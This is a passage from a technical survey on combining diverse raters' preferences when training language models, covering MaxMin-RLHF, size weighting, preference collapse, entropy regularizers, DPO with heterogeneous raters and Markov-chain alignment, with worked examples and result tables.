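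The second experiment used the larger Tulu2-7B, with raters who had conflicting instructions simulated by GPT-4. As the ratio of the two groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's choices fell from 70.4% to 42.0%. The next table gives the trained models' win rates against the original Tulu2-7B, as judged by GPT-4 for each group. At 10:1, the second group is the minority.

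| Method | Pair 1: first, second group | Pair 2: first, second group | Pair 3: first, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The second group does 10 to 15 points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under the single reward trained at 10:1. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning their group rewards from evenly divided raters, so the single reward trained at 1:1 is the fairer comparison, and the gain over it is 2 to 8 points. With 50 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is clear evidence that an unbalanced rater pool hurts the minority, but much weaker evidence on whether the max-min objective adds anything once the pool is balanced.

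Max-min also requires comparing how well off different groups are, which preference data can't show. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of its choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. In the example of tables and plain text, measuring each group's gain over its less preferred format leads to tables 83% of the time, because the 70% who prefer tables gain so little from them that they must get them often to match the other group's gain. Measuring each group's loss from its preferred format instead leads to tables only 17% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves more generally that, under mild conditions, if the ranking of responses has to be the same for every set of rewards that fits the raters' choices, the combined reward must be a weighted sum of the groups' rewards plus a constant. This rules out max-min unless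 the developer fixes a zero point for each group, such as its satisfaction with the starting model.

### Measuring strength of preference

The same paper argues for weighting each group's reward by its number of users, since any other weights would treat people unequally. This average still reflects strength of preference, because a group with more at stake has larger gaps between its rewards. In one of the paper's examples, three groups of equal size ask for summaries. The first gives a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second gives the short summary 4, the medium one 1 and the long one 0, and the third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. If each length's probability equals the share of users who like it best, each gets one third, but the average reward is 1.33 for a long or a short summary and only 1 for a medium one.

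Rewards are hard to measure for real raters. The paper uses a Pew survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. It estimates rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning, and weights them by group size. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, while a Borda count put "not too likely" first, although that was only the second or third preference of each group. But the paper infers rewards from how often a group's members choose each option, so the estimates measure agreement within the group, which can be complete even when members barely care about the question.

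Asking raters how much they care also gives them a reason to exaggerate if stronger preferences get more weight. Giving each rater one vote limits their influence, which is a good reason to do so for ordinary differences in taste. When the developer can observe a group's needs without relying on what raters claim, as with people who use screen readers, it can openly justify giving that group more weight.

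### Whose comparisons to collect

A developer can also favour a group by collecting more of its judgments. This makes the estimate of the group's preferences more accurate without necessarily giving them more weight. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies whose judgments to collect when a developer can afford human labels for only some comparisons and uses an AI model's predictions for the rest. The model predicts some people's preferences better than others', so the people whose preferences are predicted least accurately gain the most from being asked.

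For each person i, the researchers define the quality $U_i$ of the training data as 1 minus the average squared error of its labels. They then choose comparisons one at a time, according to an estimated value of approximately

$$\frac{s}{M}\times w_i\times (U_i+0.5)^{\rho-1}.$$

The first factor is the expected improvement in that person's data, where s is the expected error in the AI's label and M is the number of comparisons per person. The second, $w_i$, is a fixed priority for people who matter most to the application. The third favours people whose data are currently poor. At ρ = 1 it has no effect, and at ρ = −5 a given improvement counts about 1.6 times as much for someone at 77% quality as for someone at 87%. For sufficiently negative ρ, the ideal allocation approaches max-min. The AI model's errors are not known in advance, so the method estimates them by comparing the model's predictions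 with those of three other models.

Ding and colleagues tested this on personas, which are simulated people with synthetic preferences. A random 10% of the personas formed the priority group, and the budget covered 20% of the comparisons. The table shows data quality in one of the four main collections.

| Selection of comparisons | All personas | Worst-served 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
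| None (AI labels only) | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| New method, no priorities | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| New method, double priority and ρ = −5 | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

With ρ at 1, doubling the weight of the priority group, which was 10% of personas, gave it more than a third of the budget. This raised the group's data quality by 9 to 10 points across the four collections but lowered the average and the quality for the worst-served personas. Changing ρ to −5 then returned part of the budget to the other personas. Without a priority group, the same change in ρ raised quality for the worst-served personas by at most 0.3 points.

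The team next trained a language model on the mixed labels. With both priorities, training recovered 75% to 86% of the improvement in average prediction quality that a full set of true labels would have brought. The best competing method in that comparison recovered 50% to 59%. But the priorities made little difference after training. In the two collections where the researchers varied them, doing so changed no measure for the training personas by more than 0.13 points, while the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. How informative the selected comparisons were seems to have mattered more than whose they were.

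No real person supplied the preferences in this experiment, so it can't show how well the method finds people whom an AI misjudges. The design is still useful for size weighting, because every persona keeps the same number of comparisons in the final dataset and only the accuracy of the labels varies. If a developer instead collects extra comparisons from a small group and simply pools them, the group's weight increases. Dividing each comparison's weight by its group's sampling rate restores the intended weights and keeps the extra precision.

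### Objections to weighting by size

An analyst who draws the group boundaries may be able to steer the result. Size weights with first-choice shares prevent this because the result doesn't depend on how raters are grouped, although the analyst can still influence it by choosing the traits used to match raters to users. Redrawing the groups can change the result under the original definition of group preference matching, and even more easily under equal weights. With equal weights, splitting the largest group in the 45–35–20 profile by age raises the probability of response a from one third to one half, even though no rater's preferences have changed. Such a split doesn't affect max-min, because the two identical halves are equally well off, but merging a small group into a larger one can hide the small group's losses.

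One option is to protect many overlapping groups at once. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a training method that does this when the model can see which groups a user belongs to. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but also in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share. Somebody still has to choose the groups, and in the paper's test on coffee ratings, the researchers did so by judgment after looking at a reserved part of the data.

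Large groups still dominate however the analyst draws the boundaries. A group with 95% of the users gets 95% of the output, even if the method limits what groups can gain by misreporting their preferences. For matters of taste, this follows from giving users equal claims, but it serves people badly if they can't use what the majority prefers. Giving them more weight helps them only by making the output worse for others, so where possible the developer should give different users different responses. If two groups of equal size want opposite things, any shared distribution satisfies half of the users on average, while a model that knows which group a user belongs to can satisfy all of them.

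Brodkey and colleagues tested this on six overlapping groups, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They divided the satisfaction each group could get from its best fixed distribution by the satisfaction it got from the trained model, so lower ratios are better. For the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Offering all four coffees equally often gave 1.12. The population-wide methods raised average satisfaction above that of the equal mix but lowered satisfaction for several groups.

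Proportionality also gives harmful preferences a share of the output. If 2% of raters rank an insulting answer first, a model that follows first-choice shares gives that answer about 20,000 times in a million. Drawing the group boundaries differently doesn't prevent this. Other weights can make it worse. With two groups that each prefer a different one of two answers, equal weights would raise the insult's share to 50%, and weighting by strength of preference would give its supporters more influence the more strongly they felt. Majority rule excludes the insult only while its supporters are a minority.

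It is better to exclude unacceptable responses based on their content, and then count first choices among those that remain, than to require each response to reach a minimum share. A minimum share would also remove the harmless minority tastes that proportionality is meant to protect. In the 45–35–20 profile, excluding c moves its supporters to their second choice, a, which gives 65% to a and 35% to b. Rescaling the old probabilities would give 56% and 44%, because it ignores those supporters' second choice.

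Votes alone can't determine which preferences to exclude. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. The theorem shows that no rule can accept every possible set of rankings, respect every unanimous preference, and also give at least two people the final say over some matter of their own. A developer who wants to protect individuals in this way must therefore disregard some preferences or sometimes withhold a response that every rater prefers. Weighting the raters doesn't limit the power of the people who set these exclusions, so they should state and justify them publicly.

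## Training a model towards the combined distribution

Once the developer has settled the weights and exclusions, the target is a probability $p_i$ for each response i to a prompt. The language model then has to learn to give the responses at those rates. Standard training fits a reward model and then trains the language model on the rewards, and either stage can cause the language model to miss the target.

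### A reward loss built around the target

In the standard fit, the weight on "i beats j" is the share of raters who prefer i to j. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing it with a share computed from the target:

$$\min_r\;-\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

For any one pair, the sum of the two terms is smallest when $\sigma(r_i-r_j)=p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, or equivalently when $r_i-r_j=\log p_i-\log p_j$. Setting $r_i=\log p_i$ satisfies this for every pair at once, so these scores minimize the loss over all pairs, and their softmax is the target distribution.

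For the 45–35–20 profile, the new weights are 56% for a over b, 64% for b over c and 69% for a over c. These weights no longer form a cycle, but only 45% of raters actually prefer a to c. A developer should therefore use these scores only to produce the distribution, not to judge which of two responses the raters prefer.

Computing the loss requires an estimate of p for every prompt. With ten responses and five raters, at least five responses are not ranked first by any rater. A share of zero pushes a response's score towards minus infinity. If both responses in a pair have a share of zero, the pair's weight is 0/0, so the developer has to skip it.

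These estimates are noisy, but among pairs where a rater ranked at least one of the responses first, the estimated weight averages exactly $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, even with one rater per prompt. That rater's favourite beats every other response, and the rater's other preferences are ignored. In the 45–35–20 profile, the comparison of a and b then sets 45% of raters against 35%. The 20% who rank c first are not counted, and omitting such votes removes the cycle. A reward model that pools many similar prompts could therefore learn the target from one favourite per prompt, provided that each rater chooses from the whole list.

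A developer with such data could also skip the reward model and train the language model to imitate the raters' favourites. Training would minimise the average of $-\log\pi_i$ over those favourites, where $\pi_i$ is the model's probability of response i. This average is smallest when $\pi_i=p_i$. But a reward model can also score new responses that the language model writes during training.

### How policy training distorts the target

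Even a perfect reward model doesn't guarantee the right distribution. If the only aim is a high average reward, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response, which is a in the 45–35–20 profile. The usual remedy is to subtract λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually the one it started as. If the reference model gives response i with probability $q_i$, the best policy becomes

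$$\pi_i\propto q_i\exp(r_i/\lambda),$$

which is proportional to $q_i\,p_i^{1/\lambda}$ when $r_i=\log p_i$. Suppose the reference model gives a 10% of the time, b 30% and c 60%.

| Penalty strength λ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Almost zero | 100% | 0% | 0% |

No setting gives 45%, 35% and 20%. In general, λ = 1 would produce the target if the reference model gave all responses equal probability, but no real language model does that.

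Xiao and colleagues analysed this bias in 2024. At λ = 1, the trained model's odds between two responses are the reward model's odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If the reference model almost never gives one of them, neither will the trained model, however many raters prefer it. When minority preferences are almost entirely lost, they call it "preference collapse". Using other standard measures of divergence (the f-divergences) doesn't remove the bias, and stopping training early only reduces it.

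To see how lopsided real reference models are, they generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. The reference model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more even. They suspect length is a cause, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are words or parts of words) and shrinks as the text gets longer. But a long answer can also be worded in many more ways, so the reference model might express two opinions about equally often even when one particular text is far more probable than the other. These figures therefore probably overstate the collapse.

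### The matching regularizer

The 2024 paper looks for a bonus that would make the best policy equal the softmax of the rewards. Let the bonus R depend on the probability that the model gives a response, so that the developer maximizes

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,[\,r_i+R(\pi_i)\,].$$

At the maximum, $r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every response, since otherwise moving some probability from one response to another would help. Matching also requires $r_i=\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

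$$R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=-\log\pi+\text{constant}.$$

The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, so integrating and dividing by π gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The last two terms add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so only $-\log\pi$ matters. Its average is the Shannon entropy, which is larger when the model spreads its probability more evenly. This bonus is also sufficient to make the softmax of the rewards the optimal policy, because the objective then equals a constant minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that softmax.

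Entropy bonuses predate this work, but practitioners usually tune their strength. Here the strength must be exactly 1, and the rewards must also be on the right scale. If the reward model doubled every gap between scores, the 45–35–20 target would become 55%, 34% and 11%. The regularizer also carries any errors in the rewards into the trained distribution. With ordinary Bradley–Terry scores for this profile, the result would be 37%, 40% and 23%.

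### Keeping the text readable

Applying the entropy bonus directly can produce gibberish. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds each next token harder to predict. For the small model OPT-1.3B, perplexity was about 2,344 with the matching regularizer and about 7 with the KL penalty. For Llama-2-7B, it was 7.15 with the matching regularizer and 5.48 with the KL penalty.

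They suggest that the cause is the number of possible texts. With Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ strings of ten tokens, almost all of them nonsense. A softmax would give the nonsense more total probability than a good answer unless each nonsense string scored more than 100 points lower. Comparisons between real answers don't train a reward model to produce such a gap.

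One solution gives the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold, and applies the KL penalty to the rest. The best policy still matches the rewards exactly among the responses above the threshold.

To test this, they generated two responses to each test prompt and measured the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities for the pair and the reward model's. These are the Llama-2-7B results for λ = 1:

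| Method | Mismatch with rewards | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| KL penalty only | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |

The best threshold reduces the mismatch by about 30%, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B. But a mismatch of 1.57 is still large. A model would have that mismatch if it gave one response a probability of 100% while the reward model gave that response only 21%.

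The answers also became more than twice as long, and entropy fell even though the method rewards higher entropy. The entropy figures are so small that they are probably averages per token. The entropy bonus adds up over all tokens, so a model can increase it by writing longer answers instead of more varied ones.

The experiments presumably applied the thresholds to single tokens, because a 100-token answer practically never has a probability of 10% as a whole. If so, the guarantee would cover only answers in which every token is likely.

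This method lacked a reward whose softmax is the combined distribution for all the groups. The 2025 loss could supply one, but Xiao and colleagues left that to future work. Kim and colleagues later used a different method to train a small model towards proportional shares, and it also fell well short of them.

### Direct training with mixed raters

DPO avoids the separate reward model by treating the language model as a record of the rewards. If π is the best policy under a KL penalty, the gap between the rewards of i and j must be

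$$h_{ij}=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_i}{q_i}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_j}{q_j}.$$

DPO adjusts the model until $\sigma(h_{ij})$ fits the votes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* explains why this gives the wrong result when raters differ and the developer wants the average reward. Suppose half of the raters value i over j by 2 units and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 1, and i gets 69% of the votes. DPO infers a gap of only 0.80 from those votes, because the function that turns gaps into vote probabilities is curved, so the average of the raters' probabilities differs from the probability at their average gap.

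The paper's correction adds a term for the variance V of the gap across raters, replacing DPO's predicted vote share with

$$\sigma(h_{ij})+\frac{c}{2}\,\sigma''(h_{ij})\,V.$$

In the example, V is 1. With c = 1, the value the theory suggests, the inferred gap becomes 1.03. The developer can estimate V from linked comparisons, without knowing anything else about the raters. In the paper's experiments, the correction was more effective with values of c above 1.

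This is an approximation. For an exact answer, the paper assumes that every type of rater judges every pair and constructs a loss that recovers the average reward given enough data. But the loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and the paper proves that no loss of this kind can use the pairs on which they disagree.

The reason is easiest to see with two types, A and B, who follow Bradley–Terry and prefer i to j by $d_A$ and $d_B$. The chances that both choose i, both choose j, only A chooses i, and only B chooses i are in the proportions

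$$e^{d_A+d_B}\;:\;1\;:\;e^{d_A}\;:\;e^{d_B}.$$

When the two agree, the log-odds that they agree on i are $d_A+d_B$, which is twice the average gap, so unanimous verdicts determine the average exactly. Split verdicts also depend on how far apart the types are. Write the two gaps as h + t and h − t. A direct loss involves only h, and its minimum must be at the right h whatever t is. At that point, the two kinds of split verdict would contribute to the slope of the loss in proportion to $e^{t}$ and $e^{-t}$, relative to the unanimous verdicts. These contributions can cancel for every t only if both are zero, so the loss has to leave out split verdicts.

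Discarding the comparisons on which types disagree wastes a lot of data when there are many types. If ten types are all indifferent between two responses, they all pick the same one only once in 512 comparisons on average. The paper concludes that a developer who wants an exact answer without this waste must train individual reward models, which takes considerable training and storage.

Even perfect direct training on the average reward would not produce the size-weighted distribution. Averaging rewards is equivalent to multiplying the groups' distributions, each raised to the power of its group's share, whereas group preference matching adds the distributions, weighted by group size. Suppose each group in the 45–35–20 profile gives its first, second and third choices weights of 9, 3 and 1. With λ = 1 and a reference model that gives each response equal probability, training on the average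 reward leads to 36.5% for a, 38.6% for b and 24.9% for c. Adding the distributions puts a ahead of b, with 38.5% for a, 36.2% for b and 25.4% for c.

### Separate models and sets of rewards

Another way to add the distributions is to train one model per group and pick one at random for each conversation, with probability proportional to group size. Preference collapse is useful here because if each group's model always gives that group's favourite response, using the three models 45%, 35% and 20% of the time produces the first-choice shares exactly. To avoid running several models, the developer could train a single model to imitate their combined output.

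This requires knowing the groups, or inferring them with a mixture model. A method called pairwise calibration instead trains a set of reward models to disagree in the same proportions as the raters. If 65% of raters prefer a to b, then reward models with 65% of the total weight must score a above b, and likewise for every other pair. The set needn't be very large, because the rankings of 100 randomly chosen raters would reproduce each entry in the pairwise table with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

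For the 45–35–20 profile, a calibrated set must contain the three rankings in the right proportions. Other tables fit more than one profile, and so more than one calibrated set. With the earlier table of two-thirds majorities, a developer who samples a reward model and returns its highest-scoring response could return b a third of the time or never, depending on which calibrated set training produces.

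### A chain of revisions

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, use the pairwise table without fitting scores or groups. Their model starts with a response x and replaces it with y with probability

$$P(x\to y)\propto q_y\exp(U(x,y)),$$

where U(x, y) is larger the more raters prefer y to x. Repeating the step leads to a stable distribution, which serves as the target.

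A natural choice for U is the log-odds that a rater prefers y. With this U and a reference model that assigns each response equal probability, the 45–35–20 profile gives the following results.

| Stage | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After one step | 36.7% | 40.1% | 23.2% |
| After two steps | 40.5% | 36.0% | 23.5% |
| Stable distribution | 39.3% | 36.2% | 24.5% |

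After one step the result is close to the standard fit, and the second step moves a ahead of b. Koriyama and Liang prove more generally that, for tables nearly free of cycles, the first step approximates ordinary reward-based training and the second already captures most of the effect of the cyclic part. Nash learning with a KL penalty behaves the same way to a first approximation.

They also prove that the distance to the stable distribution shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, and it shrinks faster when the table is less cyclic. For this profile, each step reduces the distance to at most 74% of its previous value.

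If the profile is Bradley–Terry-embeddable, the next response doesn't depend on the current one, and a single step gives the preference matching distribution. The chain therefore extends preference matching to cyclic votes without partitioning the raters. However, it doesn't give groups their first-choice shares, and with a real reference model, that model's tendencies affect the result through $q_y$, as they do in standard training.

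### When the list of responses has no end

So far the list of responses has been fixed, but a language model can write an unlimited number of answers, and raters see only a few. First-choice shares depend on which ones they see. If raters in the 45–35–20 profile see only a and c, 45% choose a and 55% choose c. Adding b leaves a at 45% but reduces c to 20%.

The lists usually come from the model's own samples, so how often it gives each answer can distort the target before training starts. Suppose the reference model again writes a, b and c 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and each rater picks the best of four samples. About two thirds of the lists contain no a, and the raters' choices are 16% a, 50% b and 34% c. Showing every rater one example of each kind of answer would avoid this.

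Like the standard fit, DPO is sensitive to how often each response appears in the comparisons. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, two equally common types of rater disagree about which of three responses is best. Raising the third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two DPO prefers.

Paraphrases cause a further problem. Halpern and colleagues describe the candidate list as a sample from a much larger space, in which the number of versions of one answer is often arbitrary. They report a proposal that adding a near-copy should give both versions nearly the same reward and hardly affect unrelated responses. This requirement is hard to combine with fixed shares. In the earlier example, the raters are evenly split, and the candidates are one short answer and nine paraphrases of a long one. If the long answers keep the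 score they would have had without the copies, a softmax gives them 90% of the probability in total. To keep their total at 50%, each must score 2.2 lower than the short answer.

The developer could instead set shares for kinds of answer and leave the wording to the reference model. If kind k should make up a share $P_k$ of the output and the reference model produces it with frequency $Q_k$, every answer of that kind gets the reward

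$$r=\log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}.$$

With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy then gives each kind of response its intended share and words the responses as the reference model would. For the reference model above, rewards of 1.50 for a, 0.15 for b and −1.10 for c give shares of 45%, 35% and 20%. Nonsense stays rare because the reference model seldom writes it.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a different kind of answer, and a classifier has to recognize each kind reliably. Rare kinds are the hardest to get right. If the reference model produces a kind only once in 10,000 answers, the developer needs a very large sample to estimate its frequency, and training will seldom produce an example to reward.
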